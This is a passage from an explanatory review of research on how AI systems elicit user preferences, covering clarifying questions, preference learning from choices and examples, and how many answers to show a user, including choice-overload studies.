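On 78 new requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details by questioning a patient simulated user, and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained model 13.6 percent. The same number of questions added about 13 points for the untrained model and 65 for the trained one.

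The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, it asked too few, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the trained models and types of user. In training, the assistant had always asked a set number of questions, so it had never practised this decision. A version trained on simulated users who could lose patience at any point did slightly worse with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones.

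### The same model with real people

The team then tested the patient-trained model with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions from either the trained or the untrained model. Participants could stop at any time, and the software then generated one image. A bonus for close matches gave them a reason to keep going.

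| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, participants answered fewer questions, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer to the photograph. The gains in similarity were roughly twice as large, though both gains were small on a scale with a maximum of 1. The advantage was clearest among people who answered three to five questions, with no reliable difference among those who answered none or one.

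After adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions, each of the trained model's questions was 21 words longer on average, and each of people's answers was 17 words longer. The team did not ask participants how demanding they found the exchanges, so the study shows that participants saved time but not necessarily effort.

Some of the improvement may have come from the trained model asking broader questions. The untrained model often asked narrow ones, such as whether a statue was Roman or Greek, while the trained model more often asked what details to include in the background or the foreground. These broad questions let people describe several things at once, so participants were partly writing a longer prompt in stages. That may still be useful, because a question about the background reminds people to describe it.

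Participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout. They knew what they wanted and only had to convey it, so the study doesn't show whether the questions would help people who are still deciding. Their median first prompt was 74 words, far longer than most chat prompts, probably because of the bonus. The study compared the trained model only with the same small model before training, and a much stronger model might ask good questions without special training.

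### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and examples

The best-known study of question formats, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to learn the preferences of 388 people in three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their views. Some wrote a prompt, some answered open or yes-or-no questions generated by GPT-4, some judged examples that GPT-4 had made up, such as an unusual email address, and others judged existing articles. Everyone then made decisions about new cases, and the study tested how well GPT-4 could predict those decisions.

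GPT-4's questions and examples led to better predictions than written prompts in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three areas, although the result for stealing bread is uncertain because there were too few participants. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and they found yes-or-no questions and examples easier.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete example can reveal an exception that the user forgot when stating the rule.

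These results seem to conflict with those of Pranav M R and colleagues, whose model learned to ask fewer yes-or-no questions, but the two studies limited different things. Li and colleagues gave people five minutes, so the model could ask more questions when each was quick to answer. Pranav M R and colleagues limited the number of questions in training, so the model did best by learning as much as possible from each answer. By the earlier estimates, a user could tap answers to four or five yes-or-no questions in the time it takes to type one ten-word answer. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities, but only if the model already knows which possibilities to ask about.

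This suggests starting with an open question when the model has little idea what the user wants, and using closed ones to settle specific choices. Multiple-choice questions suit specific choices because users only have to recognise the right option. If that option is missing, users may pick the nearest one and mislead the model, so a text box for other answers is a simple safeguard. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants could type freely even when answering a yes-or-no question, and some used this to explain their reasons. Users can also easily say which of two results they prefer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found in *Asking Smarter Questions* that this format worked better when a robot also told people which aspect to focus on.

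### Questions and controls inside the result

A model can also put its questions in a draft, next to the parts they concern. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates small applications, such as trip planners, and adds marks where it has made a decision for the user. Some marks offer alternative layouts, some contain a question, and some show part of the design as a rough sketch. Twelve people used the system for three tasks each.

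Participants acted on 139 of the 330 marks. They said that 63 percent of the 169 preferences they rated had arisen when they saw the mark, and that the rest had already been on their mind. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the first version if they hadn't seen the alternatives.

This complicates the value-of-information formula, which treats the user's preferences as fixed and the question as a way to uncover them. If a question helps create a preference, the model can't calculate the question's value from what the user wanted beforehand. It is also harder to say whether the user is better off, since someone who would have been happy with a list may now spend five minutes choosing between a list and a calendar. When participants chose something through a mark, they picked one of the displayed options 79 percent of the time, so the system's suggestions had a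 lot of influence over what they ended up with.

The 63 percent is also a self-report from a small group, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the system with one that had no marks. Some of their other findings are useful for design:

- People acted on 50 percent of the prominent marks and 37 percent of the subtle ones.
- They acted on 24 percent of marks the first time they appeared, but only 13 to 15 percent when the system showed them again.
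- They gave the marks they ignored almost the same rating for being welcome as the marks they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5).

The last result means a designer can't judge a question only by how often people answer it. Some participants liked seeing an alternative because it confirmed that they preferred what they had. But one participant who had wanted the system to ask more summed up their wishes as "need better questions, not more questions".

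Users find it hard to say in words how much of something they want, even when the question is good. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a participant who had asked for a shorter text complained, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." The study let people turn phrases in their prompts into controls. "Funny" could become a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter with plus and minus buttons, the audience a drop-down menu, and "add a table" an on-off switch.

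The sliders change the model's probabilities directly. For each token, the software calculates how much the word "funny" in the prompt changes the probability of every candidate, then strengthens or weakens that effect according to the slider. If "funny" doubles a token's probability, a setting of 2 quadruples it, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. A setting of 0 removes the effect. In an automated test on a seven-point scale, moving the slider up one point raised the rated intensity of a style by 0.61 points on average. Writing a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", raised it by only 0.32 points per step.

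Twelve people, all daily users of language models, then tried to reproduce target texts with and without the controls. Each target had four required features, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. With the controls, their texts had an average of 3.61 of these features, compared with 3.31 when they could only write prompts. They used sliders mostly for tone and switches to include or leave out a piece of content. About half of the controls they created were sliders, but sliders accounted for 86 percent of the adjustments.

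The difference is modest, and both conditions used the small Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model might have narrowed it by following written instructions better. The targets also told participants which features to aim for. Eight of the twelve said they would often prefer plain prompting for simple tasks, where setting up controls is extra work. Users also need some time to learn the sliders, and one participant had to try the maximum before understanding the middle settings. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest support for controls in writing where the content stays the same but the style needs several rounds of adjustment.

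### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Most research on clarifying questions uses simulated users, because training can require a great many conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues ran about 150,000 conversations, which would have been impractical with people. Their study with real users is the best evidence here that a skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones.

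After training, a model that could choose how many questions to ask asked simulated users more of them. But real participants, who could decide when to stop, answered fewer questions from the trained model than from the untrained one. The team suspects that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, whereas the simulated users ran out of patience according to a fixed formula.

Simulated users are also more disciplined than real people. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instructs its simulated user to answer only the one point the assistant asked about, stay under 20 words and push back if a question is vague. Real people guess, add things nobody asked about and change the subject. The participants who described photographs gave answers such as "Im not sure but maybe the left". A model trained only with disciplined users may treat a guess like this as fact.

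Strict instructions are useful because a simulated user that revealed everything at the first vague question would teach the assistant to ask vague questions. Pranav M R and colleagues found that only 1 percent of the hidden details in answers to their patient-trained model came up without a related question. But 31 percent of the answers revealed two or more details at once, which may have encouraged the broad questions the model later asked people.

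How well simulated users match real people also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 playing people with invented biographies or moral views. The methods that worked best with these characters generally also worked best with real participants for articles and email addresses, but not for stealing bread. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject answers, and people agreed with 72 of 89. That is good enough for comparing methods that differ a lot, but it could hide a small difference.

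Another problem is that these simulated users are given a fixed goal from the start. The one in the image study had a complete description of the photograph, so researchers could use it to test whether the assistant found out what the description contained. But its goal couldn't change when it saw a draft, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants often looked at a draft and realised that they wanted something else. Researchers could give a simulated user a rule for changing its goal, but they would first need to know how real people change theirs.

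## Learning what users want from their choices and examples

Someone who can't say how funny a retirement speech should be may still know which of two openings they prefer. A system can learn from that choice, from the changes the person makes to a draft, or from a speech they gave at an earlier party. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices show they want a revealed preference. Choosing takes less skill with words than writing a prompt, but the system then has to infer why the user made that choice.

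### Choices and prompts compared

Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using lotteries. Their 267 subjects, all US adults from an online panel, first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a certain prize or an 80 percent chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing it and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose between 13 new but similar pairs.

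Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices from different information about each person. Its decisions could determine the subjects' bonus, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
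| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices were enough to match the written prompt, provided they came from the harder questions. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better, so almost everyone chose it and Claude could learn little about the person from that choice.

Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so text can hold the necessary information. People's own prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Lack of effort may also contribute, since the gap was smaller among people who described themselves as more patient.

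Results varied widely between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46 percent of subjects and prompts for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. Choices had the biggest advantage among people who broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Someone who switches like this has a more complicated preference to describe, and may not know they have it.

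Subjects also had to decide whether an agent should use their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from guessing. Most picked the one they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. Simply letting users decide how to communicate their preferences may therefore not help them much.

### Why the gap is small and how far it applies

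The difference between 74 percent accuracy with the person's choices and 71 percent with their prompt is less than half a decision out of 13. But Claude already got 65 percent right without knowing anything about the person, because people's tastes in lotteries overlap a great deal, so the choices added nine points and the prompt added six. Accuracy probably could not have gone much higher, since people are not fully consistent about lotteries and the economic model did no better than Claude.

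The design favoured the written prompts in one way and the earlier choices in another. People wrote their prompts after making 13 choices, with those choices on the screen, which probably helped them notice what they cared about. Most chat users get no such preparation. The earlier choices were an unusually good guide because the new lotteries were close variants of the old ones, and two differed only in having prizes ten times as large.

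It is hard to say how much of this would hold for writing or design. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, so there are few possible reasons for choosing it. But someone who prefers one draft speech to another may like its length, its opening joke or the fact that it leaves out the office move. Some wishes are also much easier to state than to reveal through choices. A traveller can type "under €80" in a second or two, while a system might need a long series of ticket choices to infer the limit.

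*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It models people searching for a partner through AI imitations of the candidates. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person works better than searching among any number of imitations. But complicated preferences are also harder to put in a prompt, so this result doesn't show whether complexity would hurt learning from choices more than it would hurt prompting.

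In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and Claude agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61 percent of pairs, while guessing would get 50 percent. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people. It would be useful to know how well the agents would have done after seeing each person choose between a few pairs of books.

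### Differences in people's ability to instruct an agent

People's prompts for the lotteries differed partly because their tastes differed. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) removed this difference by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could sell the car elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 in between. Participants earned more when their agents won a larger share of it, and they could test their prompts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

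Results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Measured personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, and the content of the prompts explained 63 percent. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

However, the experiment measured bargaining skill as well as communication. A participant could tell the agent exactly what to do and still have chosen a poor strategy. At a negotiation contest that MIT Sloan reported on, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. A system that learned from those participants' choices would have learned the same mistaken strategy.

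### How comparisons narrow down a preference

Suppose a system knows that a user has one of 16 equally likely taste profiles, made up of four traits: short or long, formal or casual, funny or serious, plain or ornate. If it shows two drafts that differ only in length, the user's choice leaves eight profiles. Three more comparisons, one for each remaining trait, leave four, two and then one, so four choices are enough to identify the profile (2⁴ = 16).

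Real users' answers are less reliable. If each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The system could compare each trait twice and add a third comparison if the first two disagree. That takes 8.7 comparisons on average and raises the chance of finding the right profile to 89 percent. This assumes the errors are independent. The repeat comparisons should therefore use new drafts, because a user who picked the longer draft for its good story would probably pick it again.

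Real drafts rarely differ in only one trait, and nobody can list every possible taste. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, deal with this by describing each answer with a list of numbers and a user's taste with a list of weights. In their simplest example, the numbers are how spicy a dish is and how plant-based it is. Suppose dish A scores 0.8 and 0.2, and dish B scores 0.2 and 0.6. A user with weights s and p prefers A if

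0.8s + 0.2p > 0.2s + 0.6p

which simplifies to p < 1.5s. Choosing A therefore rules out every taste in which p is more than 1.5 times s. The next comparison removes another slice of the remaining tastes.

UserAlign first generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. It then asks the user to choose between its current best guess and the answer that could beat it by the most under any taste not yet ruled out. It stops when no remaining taste would make another answer much better. An earlier version allowed for mistaken choices, using the same formula that reward models use to predict rankings, but it needed too many comparisons. The final version treats every choice as correct.

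The team tried it with 960 people, who asked for food suggestions or pictures of a video game hero. Half played a character described to them and half followed their own taste. At the end, they compared the selected answer with the one the model would normally have given. These are the results for people following their own taste:

| Method | Food, after 5 choices | Food, after 10 | Images, after 10 | Images, after 20 |
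|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79% | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| Choices between random pairs | 73% | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| Random answer, no choices | 44% | 44% | 42% | 42% |

The figures show how often people preferred the selected answer to the normal one. Most of the benefit came from asking people to choose at all. Picking the pairs carefully helped with food, but for images the extra gain was within the margin of error. Some participants may have favoured an answer at the end because they remembered choosing it earlier.

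### Choosing pictures instead of editing prompts

UserAlign can only return something from its original pool. The earlier *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) was similarly limited to searching a fixed set of prompts. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) lets the options change as the user chooses.

The user types a short prompt naming the main objects, and the system writes nine versions of it and shows an image for each. The user clicks on the images they like. For the next round, the system keeps the prompts for those images, rewrites the rejected prompts to be more like them, and combines the chosen prompts into new ones. If the prompts become too similar, it makes larger changes. One participant started with "a bird flying in a futuristic, cyberpunk city" and had a close match to the target picture by the third round.

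Sixteen people compared this system, called APPO, with three alternatives: a tool for editing prompts, a system that took written feedback on the images, and one that asked clarifying questions. Each person used every system twice, once to copy a picture and once to make something of their own. They needed fewer than four rounds on average with APPO, compared with more than six with the editing tool. They also spent less time with APPO than with any alternative, not counting the roughly 20 seconds they waited for each set of nine images. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, they reported less mental demand and effort with APPO, but no less time pressure.

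But participants felt less able to express themselves when they could only click. The system also failed to produce a satisfactory image in two of its 32 trials. In one, a participant wanted Jörmungandr, the sea serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name and described "a big creature" with a coiled body. The system generated various fantasy animals over ten rounds, but never the serpent. In the other, a participant chose several images that each had one feature they wanted, hoping the system would combine them, but it couldn't identify which features had prompted the choices.

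All the participants were aged 24 to 28, and the images came from Stable Diffusion XL, an older model. Current image models follow written instructions more closely, which might help people who edit prompts more than those who click.

Letting people choose more than one image gives the system more information. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lets users select any subset of the images shown. Picking one favourite out of nine images conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, while accepting or rejecting each image conveys up to nine bits. The real amount is lower because users tend to accept or reject similar images together.

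### Learning from a few examples

An example of what the user wants gives a system more information than a choice between two drafts that may both be wrong. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used fewer than ten examples to adapt a model to one person's writing. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the person's own text is better than anything the model writes for the same request. The model writes many attempts, and DITTO pairs each one with the person's text to create a comparison that the person didn't have to make. DITTO then trains the model on these comparisons and repeats the process with the model's new attempts.

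In a test of DITTO, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4 to serve as examples. DITTO's win rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves, and 23.9 points higher than that of putting the examples in the model's prompt. Shaikh and colleagues estimate that learning from examples this way takes about a tenth as many samples from each person as learning from pairwise choices.

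Those results come from much weaker models than today's, and training a separate model for every user is inconvenient. In the lottery experiment, Claude needed no training to use a person's choices. That doesn't prove that a current model can pick up a writing style as easily, but it is a good reason to try putting examples in the prompt first.

The effort of providing an example depends mostly on whether it already exists. Writing ten 100-word emails from scratch would take about 40 minutes at the composing speed given earlier, while pasting ten old ones takes a minute or two. Edits can take no extra effort if the user was going to correct the draft anyway. Old examples can mislead the AI, though, if a user provides emails to close colleagues as examples for a letter to a client.

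### What choices cost in time

Users have to look at the options before choosing one, even though choosing feels easy. The table uses Shannon's estimate of one bit per character and the typing and reading speeds from earlier sections.

| What the user does | Time | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Taps yes or no | 6 seconds | 1 bit |
| Reads a question and types a ten-word answer | 28 seconds | 60 bits |
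| Writes a 40-word prompt | 96 seconds | 240 bits |
| Reads two 50-word passages and picks one | 25 seconds | 1 bit |
| Reads two 400-word answers and picks one | 200 seconds | 1 bit |

Although writing comes out well ahead by this count, two choices in the lottery experiment, worth at most two bits, predicted people just as well as prompts averaging about 40 words. Claude would probably have assumed much of what people wrote anyway, such as that they wanted a good chance of winning. As with clarifying questions, an answer is valuable only if it changes what the system does.

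Time is a better basis for comparison. If each lottery choice takes under 48 seconds, two take less time than writing the average prompt did. Two choices between pairs of 400-word answers take nearly seven minutes, long enough to write a prompt of more than 150 words. Ten UserAlign-style comparisons of answers that long would take at least 18 minutes, even if each round added only one new answer. Ten separate pairs of 50-word samples would take about four minutes.

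Asking users to choose between options works well for images, colours, opening lines and other things that people can judge at a glance. For longer work, a yes-or-no question takes less time than a comparison if the user can answer it. "Do you want jokes?" takes six seconds to answer, but a user who doesn't know may need to see the jokes first.

### Where inference from choices goes wrong

A choice shows only which of the available options a person liked better. If nine images all have neon lighting, picking one doesn't show whether the user wants neon. A user may also choose the shorter of two drafts because the longer one gets a name wrong, and then keep getting short drafts. Including some very different options helps the system learn whether the user wants neon, but it doesn't help the system distinguish a taste for brevity from a dislike of errors. To do that, the system would have to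 ask the user or test its guess with another pair of drafts.

Tastes can also change during the process. Li, Liao and Holz suggest giving recent choices more weight, because people form clearer goals as they see more images and their early choices may no longer apply. UserAlign gives every choice full weight. If people answer wrongly 10 percent of the time, there is only a 35 percent chance that ten choices are all correct, and a single error can rule out the user's actual taste. Pădurean and colleagues defend this approach for short sessions on one task, and their participants mostly liked the results. An answer can be good enough even when the inferred taste is slightly off. The risk is greater if a product stores the inferred taste and uses it for months.

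Sometimes a person's choices are consistent but aren't what they would want a system to follow. For example, someone who asked for blunt criticism of their business plan may keep picking the reply that praises it. Ellis and Huang found that models handle such conflicts differently, which users would have no way of knowing. When the model had both a person's choices and their prompt, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time.

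Users have more trouble correcting an inference they can't see. APPO hid its prompts during the study to minimize effort, although the prompts are readable and users could edit them. Consistent results don't guarantee that an inference is correct. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) ran its prompt search twice for each of three users and found similar styles each time, such as a weathered concrete wall and a mystical forest for one user. But both searches for each user relied on the same model of that user's taste, so any error in the model would have affected both.

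A system could show users a written summary of what it has inferred. Claude's summaries of people's lottery choices were about 260 words long, which takes a little over a minute to read, and they predicted new choices nearly as well as the original choices did. Spotting a mistake in a summary should be easier than writing a summary from scratch. But Ellis and Huang didn't ask subjects to check the summaries, and people who misjudge whether their choices or their prompts represent them better might also approve a wrong summary.

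## Deciding how many answers to show

A user who gets ten drafts of a retirement speech is more likely to find a very good one than a user who gets one, but reading them all takes 17 minutes. Past some number, another draft isn't worth the time it takes to read. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of that number, and research on choice helps show how far to trust the estimate.

### What each extra answer adds

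Suppose the value to the user of a model's possible answers to a request follows a bell curve, with the average at 0 and differences measured in standard deviations. About one answer in six is then worth more than 1. If the user reads several answers and picks the best, each additional answer improves the pick on average, but by less than the one before. The table also subtracts 0.15 per answer for the time spent reading. If each answer takes 100 seconds to read, this assumes the user would be willing to spend about 11 minutes to get an answer one standard deviation better.

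| Answers shown | Value of the pick, perfect judgement | After reading costs | Value of the pick, weaker judgement | After reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.43 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 0.71 | −0.49 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.63 | 0.88 | −1.52 |

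If users judge the answers perfectly, the second answer adds 0.56, the third 0.28, the fourth 0.18 and the fifth 0.13. The fifth adds too little to be worth reading, so it is best to show four.

The "weaker judgement" columns assume a correlation of 0.5 between how good the user thinks an answer is and how much it is worth to them. Such a user picks the better of two answers about two-thirds of the time. This halves every gain and lowers the best number of answers to show to two, which is only slightly better than three.

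The assumption most likely to fail is that the answers are independent, because answers from one model to one prompt have a lot in common, including their mistakes. If a user asked about tranexamic acid without mentioning tonsil surgery, five reports would probably all cover the wrong kind of bleeding. If a share r of the variation in value is common to all the answers in a set, the gains are multiplied by √(1 − r). When r is three-quarters, the gains halve, and even a perfect judge should read only two answers.

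The calculation also assumes that the tenth answer is no more tiring to read than the first. And it assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, so it would understate the value of a large set for requests such as naming a company, where most answers are dull and a rare one is brilliant.

Software can do some of the choosing. If a reward model scores 16 answers and the user sees only the top one, the result is worth 1.77 times the correlation between the model's scores and this user's taste, minus 0.15 for reading it. A correlation of 0.33 is enough to match the 0.43 that a perfect judge gets from reading four answers. Showing several answers therefore makes most sense when software can't predict what the user will like, as with the tone of a speech, and little sense for code that an automatic test can check.

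### Choice overload

In this calculation, reading time is the only harm from showing more answers. Choice overload would be another if more options made people choose worse, enjoy their choice less or give up.

The best-known evidence comes from *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). The researchers offered grocery shoppers a coupon and a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the smaller one. If each jam had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, a 30 percent purchase rate with 6 jams would imply 76 percent with 24. In another experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared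 with 6.3.

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. On average, larger sets made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero (95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12). One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no overload.

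The average hides large differences, and some of the individual results that Scheibehenne and colleagues list are relevant to AI answers. A positive number means that people did worse with the larger set:

- When people chose chocolates, the effect was −0.36 for those with a clear idea of their ideal chocolate and 0.72 for those without one.
- When people chose pencils, it was −0.12 if the pencils differed in one attribute and 0.81 if they differed in six.
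- With chocolates again, it was 0.08 without time pressure and 1.21 with it, although each of these groups had only 21 people.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. The overall effect of larger sets became statistically significant once the analysis accounted for these four conditions.

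Large studies since then have had mixed results. *Set Size and Donation Behavior* (Lindkvist and Luke, 2022) offered 501 people between 2 and 80 charities and found no meaningful differences in how likely they were to donate. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) had more than 2,248 people decide how much of £2.50 to give away, and those with more charities to choose from gave more and had a better experience. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2024 study of online shopping by Long, Sun and colleagues found that as few as three recommended products can be too many. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* found that a wider selection on a food delivery platform attracted new customers but reduced how often people ordered.

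It is fairly well settled that having more options doesn't generally harm people, and that the jam study can't justify a universal limit. There is also good evidence that overload happens under some conditions, but researchers haven't found the number of options at which it begins. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no straight-line relationship between the size of the large set and the size of the effect. Their analysis also suggests some publication bias, since published experiments reported more overload than unpublished ones.

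Many chat users meet the conditions for overload, because they are often unsure what they want and are choosing between long texts that differ in many ways. But the shoppers could leave without buying jam, whereas someone who needs a speech by Friday will probably use one of the drafts. An overloaded user may take the first acceptable draft and ignore the rest, which would waste the extra answers but leave the user no worse off than if they had seen only one.

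### Liking many AI answers and choosing well among them

The chocolate experiment suggests that people may enjoy having many options without choosing well from them. *Decisions With ChatGPT* (2023) reports five studies of recommendations from ChatGPT. People tended to respond favourably even to 60 options, and they preferred ChatGPT to other recommenders, especially when there were many options. These results concern people's reactions and don't show that anyone picked a better restaurant or hotel from 60 suggestions than they would have from six.

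Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) measured both opinions and behaviour in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*. They had 156 people write four short emails each while GPT-2, a much older model, suggested phrases of up to four words.

| Phrases suggested at once | Lists from which people used a phrase | Time to pick one | Time per email | Found the number "just right" |
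|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 196 seconds | – |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 seconds | 188 seconds | 34% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.0 seconds | 209 seconds | 62% |
| 6 | 19% | 5.5 seconds | 247 seconds | 44% |

Showing three suggested phrases instead of one raised use of the suggestions by five percentage points, and showing six instead of three raised it by another four. When people had more phrases to choose from, they also edited the ones they accepted less often, which suggests a better fit. Three suggestions didn't reliably slow people down, but six added almost a minute per email compared with one. People who weren't native English speakers gained more from the longer lists, perhaps because they were looking for wording they couldn't easily produce themselves.

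With six suggestions, people chose the first one in 5.8 percent of lists and the last in 1.6 percent. Buschek and colleagues put the most likely phrases first, so the gap could reflect better suggestions at the top as well as inattention to those lower down. They didn't rate the finished emails, so we don't know whether the extra minute produced better ones.

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to find the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drone designs. When the students saw only performance data, 97 percent found the best of two designs, 48 percent the best of eight and 41 percent the best of 16. Part of that decline is inevitable, since guessing would succeed 50, 12.5 and 6.25 percent of the time. Under the standard assumption that students who didn't know the answer guessed at random, 94, 40 and 37 percent knew it. After this correction for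 guessing, accuracy still fell sharply between two designs and eight, but only slightly between eight and 16.

Even the first drop may not be due to the number of designs, because each set came with a different problem. In the two-design problem, the better drone hovered for twice as long, lifted almost twice as much and cost less, so choosing it involved no trade-off. In the eight-design problem, the best drone lifted the most by far but cost $995, while another cost $623 and hovered for about as long. Someone who cared about cost could reasonably have picked the cheaper one. The scoring also counted lifting power twice, once including the drone's own weight and once without it. Xu and colleagues say they didn't set out to test the number of options.

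The students did much worse when they saw pictures as well as data. Only 64 percent found the better of the two drones, and many switched to the one that looked more conventional. Designers who want people to choose well from AI-generated options may gain more from changing what they show about each option than from showing fewer options.

Even if users really do find the best answer less often in a larger set, they may still end up with a better answer. The user with weaker judgement in the earlier calculation finds the best of two answers two-thirds of the time and the best of 16 much less often. But the average value of the answer they pick rises from 0.28 to 0.88, because the third- or fourth-best of 16 is usually better than the best of two. An experiment on set size should therefore measure how good the chosen answer is and how long the user took to choose it.

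### Several answers as a warning

For factual questions, a second answer can be useful even if the user doesn't want a choice, because a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

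People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI. With two passages, a conflict improved their scores on questions about the content, and several said it made them read more carefully. With three passages, a conflict had no significant effect on the scores, and some people went with the majority of the passages.

Agreement among the passages could mislead readers. Of the 19 people who had the right answer before reading and then saw only passages that gave the wrong answer, Germany, 18 switched to Germany, including 15 of the 16 who had seen the error two or three times. Among people who started with a different answer from most of the passages, 95 percent adopted the majority answer when all the passages agreed, compared with 70 percent when the three passages disagreed.

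The experiment used only one question, and the passages came from GPT-3.5, which made more factual errors than current models do. Still, it suggests that two answers are enough to reveal a conflict and a third may not help much. It also shows the risk when answers aren't independent, since a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time and the user may take the repetition as confirmation.

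### What an agent gains from offering several options

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that booked flights, hotels and other parts of a trip for simulated users, who only hinted at what they wanted. For each part, the agent searched up to about 19 options, of which one was best and three others were acceptable. The best option scored 1, an acceptable one 0.8 and anything else 0.

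The GPT-4o agent scored 0.71 when it could offer several options and 0.33 when it could offer only one. Across the 11 models tested, scores were about 40 percent lower with one option. The weakest models' scores dropped the least, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.18 either way.

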